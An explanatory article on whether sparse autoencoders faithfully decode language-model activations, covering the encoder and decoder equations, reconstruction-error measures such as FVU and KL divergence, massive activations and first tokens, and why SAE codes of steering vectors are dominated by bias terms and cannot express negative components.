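# Do sparse autoencoders stay faithful on out-of-distribution activations?

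## What a sparse autoencoder computes, and what a faithful reading is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, into a short list of features that people can try to name, such as "this passage is in Portuguese", "this token opens a quotation" or "this request concerns drug doses". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to inspect models and change their behaviour, and some hope to monitor models with them. They train an SAE on a model's internal states as it processes ordinary text, but many of the states they most want to read come from a model that is under attack, has been trained further, or has had an extra vector inserted into it. Whether the features still mean anything in those cases depends partly on what an SAE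 computes and partly on which kind of accuracy the person reading them needs.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. These numbers can encode what the token means in context, such as that "bank" refers to the side of a river.

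In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the activation. It adds to it. With $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell ,$$

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at this position. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. It is a popular place to attach an SAE, and an unforgiving one, since whatever later layers receive from earlier ones passes through it.

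There is no reason to expect that a residual stream activation can be read one number at a time. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), one could rotate all the coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different numbers. The neurons inside an MLP are better candidates for reading individually, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It can do so if few features are active at once, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

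Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and recent work disputes it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons have one main function, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Even if they are right about neurons, the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so anyone interpreting that stream still has to find meaningful directions.

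### The equations

An SAE looks for them by learning a dictionary of $M$ directions, with $M$ much larger than the number of dimensions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of between about 16,000 and a million directions. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $f(x)$, and a decoder turns the code back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

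$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

For each feature $i$, the encoder computes a pre-activation by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's encoder direction and adding a bias. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets almost all pre-activations to zero, and the nonzero outputs are the strengths of the active features. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, sums the results, and adds its own bias.

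A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. A good detector has to tilt away from whatever overlaps with its target, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as a set of detectors and the decoder directions as the features themselves. Most writers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE's code and for whatever the model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents" to distinguish the two. Calling a unit of the code a feature is harmless as long as nobody assumes that it matches something the model represents.

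Older dictionary methods solve a separate optimisation problem to find each vector's code. An SAE's encoder computes the code with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, which takes far less compute but loses some accuracy. This loss is called the amortisation gap.

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) \,\right],$$

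where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of activations over a large body of text, $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity.

SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. The original language-model SAEs use a ReLU, which keeps positive pre-activations and zeroes the rest, and penalise the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm). Because this penalty grows with the size of the strengths as well as their number, the strengths come out too small. A ReLU also keeps small positive pre-activations from features that are not present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold learned separately for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty then depends only on the number of active features. *Scaling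 and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest pre-activations and need no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a hybrid that fixes the total number of active features across each batch during training, and afterwards applies one fixed threshold, like a JumpReLU.

The choice between TopK and a threshold matters more on out-of-distribution inputs than on ordinary ones. A TopK SAE returns $k$ features for any input with at least $k$ positive pre-activations, so the number of active features doesn't show whether such an input is unusual. With a threshold, that number can fall to zero or rise into the thousands, and a large change can be a clue that the input is unusual.

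### What the design takes for granted

Codes cannot be negative, because ReLU and JumpReLU never output negative values and Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to their TopK code. The decoder can therefore add a feature's direction to a reconstruction but never subtract it. This is a reasonable assumption for activations, since a passage is in Portuguese to some degree or not at all. But if a vector points away from the Portuguese direction, the Portuguese feature gets a strength of zero, exactly as if it were irrelevant. Another feature, whose encoder direction is roughly opposite to the Portuguese direction, gets a positive dot product with the vector and may fire spuriously, even though nothing in the vector concerns its concept. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, identify this as one of two basic obstacles to reading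 steering vectors with an SAE.

Their other obstacle involves the biases. Activations share a large common component whatever the text, and training fits the encoder's biases to cancel it. Suppose that the dot product of one feature's encoder direction with a typical activation is about −80. The bias will settle near +80, the pre-activation will hover around zero, and only real evidence for the feature will push it over its threshold. Feed in a vector without the common component and the dot product is near zero, the pre-activation is near 80, and the feature fires hard on no evidence. Some SAEs subtract a bias from the activation before encoding it, which looks like a safeguard. It isn't one, because

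$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}),$$

which is an ordinary encoder with a different bias. Lieberum and colleagues rewrite their SAEs in this way once training is over.

The loss is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, so it doesn't limit the error outside $\mathcal{D}$. It can also be low even when the error on some rare kind of text is high. The SAE gives an output for every vector in the space, including random noise, and no output marks the input as unfamiliar. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on text like the models' own pretraining data and left out activations at the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sequence. As a result, even the first position of an ordinary prompt can lie outside the training set.

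An SAE may still handle an out-of-distribution activation well if the activation is only a new combination of directions already in the dictionary. The training loss doesn't guarantee that the SAE will succeed or that it will fail, so only experiments can settle the question.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Two numbers recur in those experiments. L0 is the number of features active on an activation, and papers usually give its mean. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

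$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_j \|x_j - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2}{\sum_j \|x_j - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose an activation lies at a squared distance of 200 from the mean, and an SAE reconstructs it from 60 active features with a squared error of 30. Its L0 is 60 and its FVU is 30/200, or 0.15. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean every time. FVU can exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, in which case the SAE does worse than predicting the mean. Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter", as in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

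On shifted data, FVU depends on which mean is used to compute the variance. Adding the same vector $v$ to every activation in a set leaves the variance around the set's own mean unchanged, but raises the average squared distance from the old mean by $\|v\|^2$. If the variance is 200, $\|v\|^2 = 400$ and the average squared error is 240, the FVU is 1.2 with the new mean and 0.4 with the old one. The same reconstructions look useless or tolerable depending on a choice that a paper may mention only in an appendix.

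### Three meanings of "faithful"

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. This is a claim about the vector, and FVU measures it.

A stronger claim is that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token predictions with the original ones. Gao and colleagues measure the change as a divergence between the two sets of predictions or as a rise in the model's prediction error. Lieberum and colleagues use the rise in prediction error as their primary metric and note that FVU ignores an error's downstream effects.

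Most readers of an SAE care about a further claim, that the features in the code are those the model represents, or uses, at that point. Barez and colleagues propose three checks on a feature. Removing it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the behaviour that goes with the concept, and its effects should match that concept and no other. Representing a feature and using it are not the same. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) stress in *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* that a feature which selectively picks out a concept may still do little when someone adds its direction to the model's activations. The feature's name also has to be right. People or language models usually name a feature after the texts on which it fires most strongly, so the name summarises its behaviour on the texts they searched and may not fit an out-of-distribution activation.

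An exact reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged. When the reconstruction is inexact, the effect on the output depends on how strongly later layers respond to the direction of the error, as well as on its size. A small error can therefore make the model's behaviour wrong, while a large one can have no visible effect.

An SAE can reconstruct the vector and preserve the model's behaviour perfectly even when its features are meaningless. Suppose a model represents "cat" and "car" as separate directions, but the dictionary contains "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Adding half of each gives exactly "cat", with non-negative strengths, but neither feature is one the model has. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per activation. It can reconstruct every activation perfectly because its directions densely cover the space, but its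 dictionary has no structure. This is an identifiability problem. When dictionary directions overlap, different sparse combinations can produce the same vector, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which combination the model uses.

Conversely, a code can contain the right features at half their proper strength, or include three correct features and omit the rest. The features it includes are right in both cases, but the model might produce nonsense if it ran on the reconstructed vector. Such errors could be acceptable in a monitor that looks for one dangerous concept, but not when someone edits the model through the SAE.

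### Ways for an activation to be unusual

An out-of-distribution activation is a vector unlike those in the SAE's training set. Text in a language or format that was rare in the training corpus can produce one. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the model itself, can make even ordinary text produce one, because the SAE learned to reconstruct activations from the model's earlier weights. An input can also come from an optimiser, a program that searches for text with a chosen effect. This case is worse than unfamiliar text alone, because the search can find exactly the rare inputs to which an average loss gives little weight.

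People can also alter the activation directly. A steering vector is a vector $v$ that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more requests or flatter its user less:

$$x' = x + \alpha v ,$$

with $\alpha$ for the strength. The sum $x'$ is a steered activation. Later layers go on computing from it, so the activations downstream shift too.

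A common recipe for $v$ is contrastive activation addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The researcher takes a set $X$ of two-choice questions and appends to each question either the answer that shows the behaviour ($y_+$) or the one that does not ($y_-$). The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations $a$ at the answer token:

$$v = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{q \in X} \left[\, a(q, y_+) - a(q, y_-) \,\right].$$

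In the version Mayne and colleagues use, the answers are the letters A and B, and the letter that stands for the behaviour is chosen at random so that the average does not simply encode a letter.

The subtraction makes $v$ less like an ordinary activation than $x'$ is. The two activations can be written as $g + s_+$ and $g + s_-$, where $g$ is the component that all activations share, so their difference is $s_+ - s_-$. The subtraction removes $g$, but the SAE's biases still offset it. Whatever was stronger in the second prompt now appears with a minus sign, which no code can express. The model never produced this vector as an activation. The steered activation $x + \alpha v$ still contains $g$, but it lies away from where it would be on ordinary text, and the distance grows with $\alpha$.

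## How large the error is on ordinary activations

SAEs leave a good part of most activations unexplained, even on the kind of text they were trained on. The error on an out-of-distribution activation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the usual error at the same layer and token position. An FVU of 0.3 would be unusually high for one public SAE but lower than usual for another.

### Reconstruction error in public SAEs

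Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured 44 public SAEs on Wikipedia text, in contexts of 128 tokens. FVU ran from 0.05 to 0.42. These are a few of their results, for SAEs on models from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| SAE collection | Model and layer | Dictionary size | L0 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16k | 82 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
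| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 128k | 58 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 64k | 57 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 16k | 24 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32k | 32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 128k | 32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

More active features and larger dictionaries both reduce the error. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, raising L0 from 42 to 82 lowers the FVU from 0.24 to 0.21, and quadrupling the dictionary size at a similar L0 lowers it to 0.18.

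The last column corrects for a distortion. In many language models a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, largely regardless of the text. Researchers call these massive activations. They are so large that most of the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component or PC1. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} ,$$

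where the content is everything outside PC1. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the reported FVU is the content FVU multiplied by $1-w_1$. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside PC1. Anyone who wants to know what a passage is about should care mostly about the second figure.

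PC1 also makes the learned features less consistent between training runs. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the PC1 component with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. Both solutions can fit equally well, so different runs learn different sets of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan excluded features even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking, between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. Even on ordinary text, then, the features that look most important can be specific to one training run.

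### What the error does to the model's predictions

The usual measure of how much a reconstruction changes the model's next-token probabilities, from $P$ to $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} ,$$

a sum over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement turns these into 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.5 + 0.1\log 0.25 \approx 0.23$. The rise in the model's prediction error depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can be zero while all the other probabilities have changed. KL divergence catches those changes.

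In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are worse than random errors of the same size. He ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens and replaced the activations at one layer at a time, once with the SAE's reconstructions and once with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

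SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but Gurnee found that scaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the predictions, so the damage had to come from the direction of the error. The effect also didn't depend on errors accumulating over many tokens, since replacing the activation at a single token with its reconstruction still did more than twice the damage of a random replacement. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while many others did far more.

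Gurnee suspected that random vectors disturb the model too little to be a fair comparison. If a model used only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in dimensions that don't matter. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a fairer baseline. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled their difference to the length of the SAE's error, and added it to the activation. A second version used the difference between two real activations. An earlier baseline had moved each activation towards another one, but this partly subtracts the original activation, and they found that the subtraction itself makes the change in output larger.

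They confirmed Gurnee's result using his baseline. With either new baseline, the divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 the covariance-matched errors did nearly as much damage as the SAE's. The comparison varied considerably between layers, though, and they could not explain why. Their summary, that SAE errors are no longer pathologically large, seems right for layer 6 but somewhat too confident for the model as a whole.

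Gurnee's measurements are still valid, but much of the anomaly came from the choice of comparison. SAE errors lie largely in directions along which real activations differ, and the model responds to those directions. This offers little reassurance to someone interpreting the features, because such an error can resemble the difference between two pieces of text.

Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the error vectors and measured how much the model's output diverged. The divergence stayed almost flat at first, then rose roughly linearly. Doubling the output change measured on ordinary text therefore won't reliably predict the effect of an error twice as long. Error size and output change are even less closely related in end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions and have large reconstruction errors but small divergences.

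Experiments on circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task, suggest that the error can carry information the model needs. When the components are SAE features, the circuit is called a *sparse feature circuit* and includes the error as an extra component. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found that removing the residual stream errors from a subject–verb agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B destroyed the circuit's performance, and that restoring a small group of features in later layers fully recovered it. The errors may contain partly formed features that become readable only in later layers, but the ablations do not establish this.

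### What the error is made of

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark, tests whether linear regression can predict SAE errors from the activations, which would be impossible if the errors were pure noise. They took about 247,000 activations from passages of 1,024 tokens, leaving out the first 200 positions because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on the rest, for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

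With $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for the error, one regression predicts its squared length and the other predicts the whole vector:

$$a^\top x \approx \|e(x)\|_2^2 , \qquad Bx \approx e(x) .$$

The score is $R^2$, the fraction of the target's variance that the regression explains. The paper's main result is that a linear map predicts over 90% of the norm of the error and about half of the error vector. In the detailed results, the scores range from 70% to 95% for the squared norm and from 15% to 72% for the vector. The vector score averages over coordinates, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so "half the error" isn't quite half of its total variance.

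Predicting the error vector is more surprising, because the SAE's reconstruction is nonlinear and one fixed matrix $B$ can still recover much of what it misses. This would happen if the SAE lacked some features. If it always missed a direction perpendicular to everything it had learned, a linear map could recover that component from the activation. The regression also corrects more than shrinkage. The predicted error has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with $x$, whereas correcting shrinkage alone would give a value near 1.

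Missing features would also make the length of the error predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular unit directions $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$. Its squared length is $\sum_i w_i^2$, while a linear predictor can only produce $\sum_i b_i w_i$. If each feature is either absent or present at one fixed strength $s_i$, then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and setting $b_i = s_i$ gives a perfect prediction. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction gets worse.

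#### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e(x) - Bx$, the nonlinear error. As the dictionary grows at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stays about the same in the middle layers of the Gemma models, and almost all of the improvement comes from the linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error falls somewhat. Allowing more active features also reduces it.

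They compared the linear and nonlinear error directly on a layer 20 SAE for Gemma 2 9B in which the two were about equally large. A new SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of 0.54, against 0.59 for one trained on the nonlinear error, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. In a wider set of SAEs from that layer, restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. Nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, and an SAE can still find some structure in it, though modestly less than in linear error.

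To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{absent}} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \;\mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x) .$$

The dense part is anything in the activation that a sparse code can't express. The introduced part comes from the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned, such as giving a feature the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. The researchers suggest that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

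None of these sources has been observed separately in real activations. The evidence for them comes from a simulation in which Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions as stand-in activations, because the features in reconstructions are known. They hid some features, added noise to imitate the dense and introduced parts, and found that the regression could tell the two kinds of noise apart, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between the added noise and the matching estimates. But when they built the stand-ins from random directions, the method failed to give the expected pattern even without noise. Its estimates therefore depend on real features being arranged roughly like the SAE's own, and whether they are is close to the question being studied.

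Another result doesn't quite fit the proposal. Choosing the code by per-sample inference, with the dictionary unchanged, cut the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost the same. If introduced error dominates the nonlinear part, most of that introduced error can't come from the encoder's choice of features alone, because the better search should then have removed more of it.

The two regression scores, the sizes of the error's parts and the effects of restoring them are measurements, but the idea that linear error consists of nameable features the SAE has not yet learned is an inference. It fits a result in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), where SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller and less linearly predictable error. However, the linearly predictable part of the error may not be interpretable.

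#### Why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on the same token by a single constant, even when the SAEs differed greatly in size. When they split each token's error into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part changed little. A token with a large nonlinear error is therefore hard for all the SAEs in the family, including those with larger dictionaries. They suggest this is because the dense and introduced parts of the error hardly change with dictionary size and make up most of the error that remains in a large SAE.

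Agreement between two SAEs of different sizes is therefore weak evidence that either result is meaningful. If both reconstruct a token badly, the token may just be hard to reconstruct, and such tokens occur in ordinary text.

Their fit to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B gives a sense of the returns to size. With $M$ features, and about 60 active at once,

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317} .$$

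This gives about 0.31 for 16,000 features and 0.22 for a million. The constant suggests a floor near 0.19, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that this floor is an extrapolation beyond any SAE measured, and no one has proved that the error is irreducible. The survey also warns that some published "dark matter" percentages are shares of activation variance, while others are shares of the paths through a model's computation that pass through error terms, and neither can be converted into the other.

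### First tokens and long contexts

Less than 1% of the tokens can largely determine the overall FVU on ordinary text. Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, was trained without extremely long activations. Delisle and Tan found that one of its layer 7 SAEs has an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than guessing the mean, and 0.24 once they excluded the longest 0.8% of activations. In contexts of 128 tokens, 0.8% is about one token per context, which suggests that most of the excluded tokens were the first in their contexts.

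Excluding the extreme activations can also make the score worse. At layer 18, the same exclusion raised the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33 because they had supplied nearly all of the variance in the denominator. Neither the good nor the bad overall score reflected the SAE's performance on the other 99% of the text.

A controlled version of this experiment shows that the problem comes from the training data. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 activations, leaving out those more than ten times the median length. Every ordinary document contains some of these long activations, which are out-of-distribution for this SAE. On the remaining tokens its FVU was 0.093, marginally better than the standard SAE's 0.094, but on all tokens it was 3.5. The model's prediction error was 5.32 with this SAE's reconstructions inserted, compared with 4.11 with the standard SAE's.

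Which tokens cause problems depends on the model and on how the prompt is prepared. Removing the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. But without Llama's usual start-of-text token, PC1 still accounts for 91% after the first position is removed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it accounts for over 99% either way. A separate baseline for first tokens is enough for GPT-2, but other models need one for activations with unusually large norms, wherever they occur.

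Context length changes the score even when the SAE performs no worse. Delisle and Tan evaluated one public SAE, for the small model Pythia 160M, in contexts of different lengths:

| Context length in tokens | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

As contexts get longer, the FVU rises fivefold while the error outside PC1 falls slightly. First tokens make up a smaller share of a longer context, so there is less of the easily reconstructed variance that keeps the FVU low. Someone who used short contexts as a baseline and then tested long documents could easily mistake the rise in FVU for the SAE breaking down.

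Early GPT-2 SAEs trained on sequences of 128 tokens preserved the model's predictions fairly well up to about the 200th token, but much less well after that. This is probably because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so later positions introduce components that were absent from the SAE's training data. Distinguishing this failure from the harmless rise in error in Pythia requires measuring either the FVU outside PC1 or the change in the model's output.

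### Recording a baseline

Before reading anything unusual, one should measure the SAE on held-out ordinary text at every layer to be used. A workable procedure is:

1. **Match the preparation.** Use the same start token, formatting and context lengths as the unusual prompts will have, and the scaling that the SAE expects. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalise each activation first. Measured on those normalised activations, the overall FVU is close to the FVU outside PC1. On the original activations it is about eleven times smaller.
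2. **Store the reference values.** Compute the mean activation and PC1 from the ordinary text, and keep both fixed. Recomputing them on the unusual data would change the yardstick along with the thing measured.
3. **Record each token.** Save its squared error, its squared distance from the mean, both again with PC1 removed, and L0. For a TopK SAE, L0 will rarely vary, but the sum of the feature strengths may.
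4. **Measure the output change.** Replace activations at one layer at a time and record the KL divergence, alongside that of a covariance-matched error of the same length. Raw divergences are easier to compare than "loss recovered", a common score that depends on whether the worst case is an activation set to zero or to the mean.
5. **Group the results.** Keep first tokens, other special tokens and extremely long activations apart, and divide the rest by position, with a boundary at the SAE's training length. For each group, report the FVU and the median and upper percentiles of the other measures, since a few tokens can dominate an average.

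Cutting 100,000 tokens into contexts of 128 gives only about 800 first tokens. If every context begins with the same special token, all 800 first-token activations are identical, because nothing comes before them. Their variance around their own mean is then zero and an FVU based on that variance is undefined, so the squared error should be divided by the activation's squared length instead.

An unusual activation can then be compared with ordinary ones from its own layer and group. If an SAE usually has an FVU of 0.25 between positions 100 and 200, and gets 0.27 on adversarial prompts at those positions, it is reconstructing the adversarial activations about as well as ordinary ones. An FVU of 0.6 would show that something has changed. However, a normal FVU doesn't guarantee that the features are right, so checking error alone can miss failures.

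## Decomposing a steering vector

People who use a steering vector often don't know everything it contains. For example, a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or modify it, is built from questions that are all about changing a language model, so it may also contain features for computer science. A steering vector has the same number of coordinates as an activation, so people can pass it through an SAE's encoder to look for such features. The encoder returns a plausible sparse code, but most of it comes from the SAE's own bias terms.

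Mayne and colleagues showed this on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, 290 to build the steering vector and 50 to test it. One question tells the model that it will be less helpful to users on the free tier and asks whether it consents. They took the vector from layer 14, where adding it changed the model's choice of answer most. They then encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 16,384 features and a mean L0 of 173.

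### Mostly bias

For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros. The table gives the five strongest features in each code, with a dash where a feature is outside that code's top five:

| Feature | Strength in the corrigibility vector's code | Strength in the zero vector's code |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | – |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
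| 15471 | – | 11.84 |

Every dot product with a zero vector is zero, so the strengths in the last column come only from the encoder biases. (The paper gives 4888's bias as 86.20, which should match the table's 89.06, but the difference is too small to matter.) The SAE's thresholds are between 1.12 and 9.86, far too low to suppress a bias that large.

Subtracting one column from the other gives a better idea of what the steering vector contributes. The steering vector accounts for about 6 of feature 4888's 95 units and only 0.4 of feature 15603's 36. Feature 12695 isn't among the zero vector's top five, so its strength there can be at most 10.74, and the steering vector must contribute at least 11.9 of its 22.64. Yet feature 12695 ranks third in the steering vector's decomposition, behind two features that also appear in the zero vector's.

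Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all six. Encoding a zero vector takes almost no effort and is worth doing before interpreting a steering vector's code.

The steering vectors are also much shorter than ordinary activations, which suggests lengthening them before encoding. This doesn't work. If $w_i$ is a feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ its bias and $s$ the scaling factor, the pre-activation is

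$$s\,(w_i \cdot v) + b_i .$$

The vector $v$ lacks the shared component that normally cancels feature 4888's bias, and scaling $v$ can't restore it. For the corrigibility vector, $w_i \cdot v$ is about +6, so making the vector ten times longer would raise feature 4888's activation from 95 to about 149.

A large enough $s$ makes the biases negligible, but the biases and thresholds also keep most features off. In the limit, a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE would activate every feature whose encoder direction has a positive dot product with $v$, possibly thousands.

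### Missing minus signs

Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts separately to look for negative components without encoding $v$ itself. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviours, 44 to 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were also stronger on the negative prompts. A figure near half is unsurprising, because swapping the positive and negative labels would turn $v$ into $-v$. But it means a code without negative numbers can't express about half of the vector's components.

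Feature 14004, for example, fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones. The vector should therefore lower it, yet its strength in the vector's code is 0.00. Feature 3517 rarely fires on either kind of prompt, but it fires on the vector. The two features have a cosine similarity of −0.82. If both directions have length 1, a vector of −5 units along 14004's direction has a dot product of $-5 \times -0.82 = 4.1$ with 3517's direction, which could be enough to activate 3517. Someone reading the code could then conclude that steering adds 3517's concept when it actually removes 14004's.

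### An example with three features

Both problems can occur even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and ordinary ones lie near (10, 0). The 10 is the shared component, and the second coordinate measures how formal the text is. The SAE has a decoder bias of (10, 0) and three features, each with the same encoder and decoder direction:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder bias | Meaning |
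|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0 | formal |
| B | (0, −1) | 0 | informal |
| C | (−1, 0) | 10 | shared component is missing |

This SAE works well on ordinary activations. The activation (10, 3) gives A = 3 and nothing else, because C's dot product of −10 cancels its bias.

Now encode the steering vector $v = (0, 2)$, which makes text more formal. The result is A = 2 and C = 10, and the reconstruction is exact:

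$$(10, 0) + 2\,(0, 1) + 10\,(-1, 0) = (0, 2).$$

The rebuilt vector is identical to the original, so it would steer exactly as well. But the strongest feature in the code is C, which serves here only to cancel the decoder's bias and stays off when someone adds $v$ to an ordinary activation. Multiplying $v$ by 5, which gives it the length of an ordinary activation, raises A to 10 but leaves C at 10.

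The opposite vector, (0, −2), gives B = 2 and C = 10. Adding it to (10, 3) gives (10, 1), which lowers A from 3 to 1 and does not activate B. The text becomes less formal, but not informal as one would expect from B = 2.

The same vector does raise B by 2 when added to (10, 0), but it lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1 when added to (10, 1). Mayne and colleagues therefore doubt that a steering vector always has a "global" interpretation, one that holds for every activation it is added to. When a dictionary contains opposed features, the right description of the vector may depend on the text.

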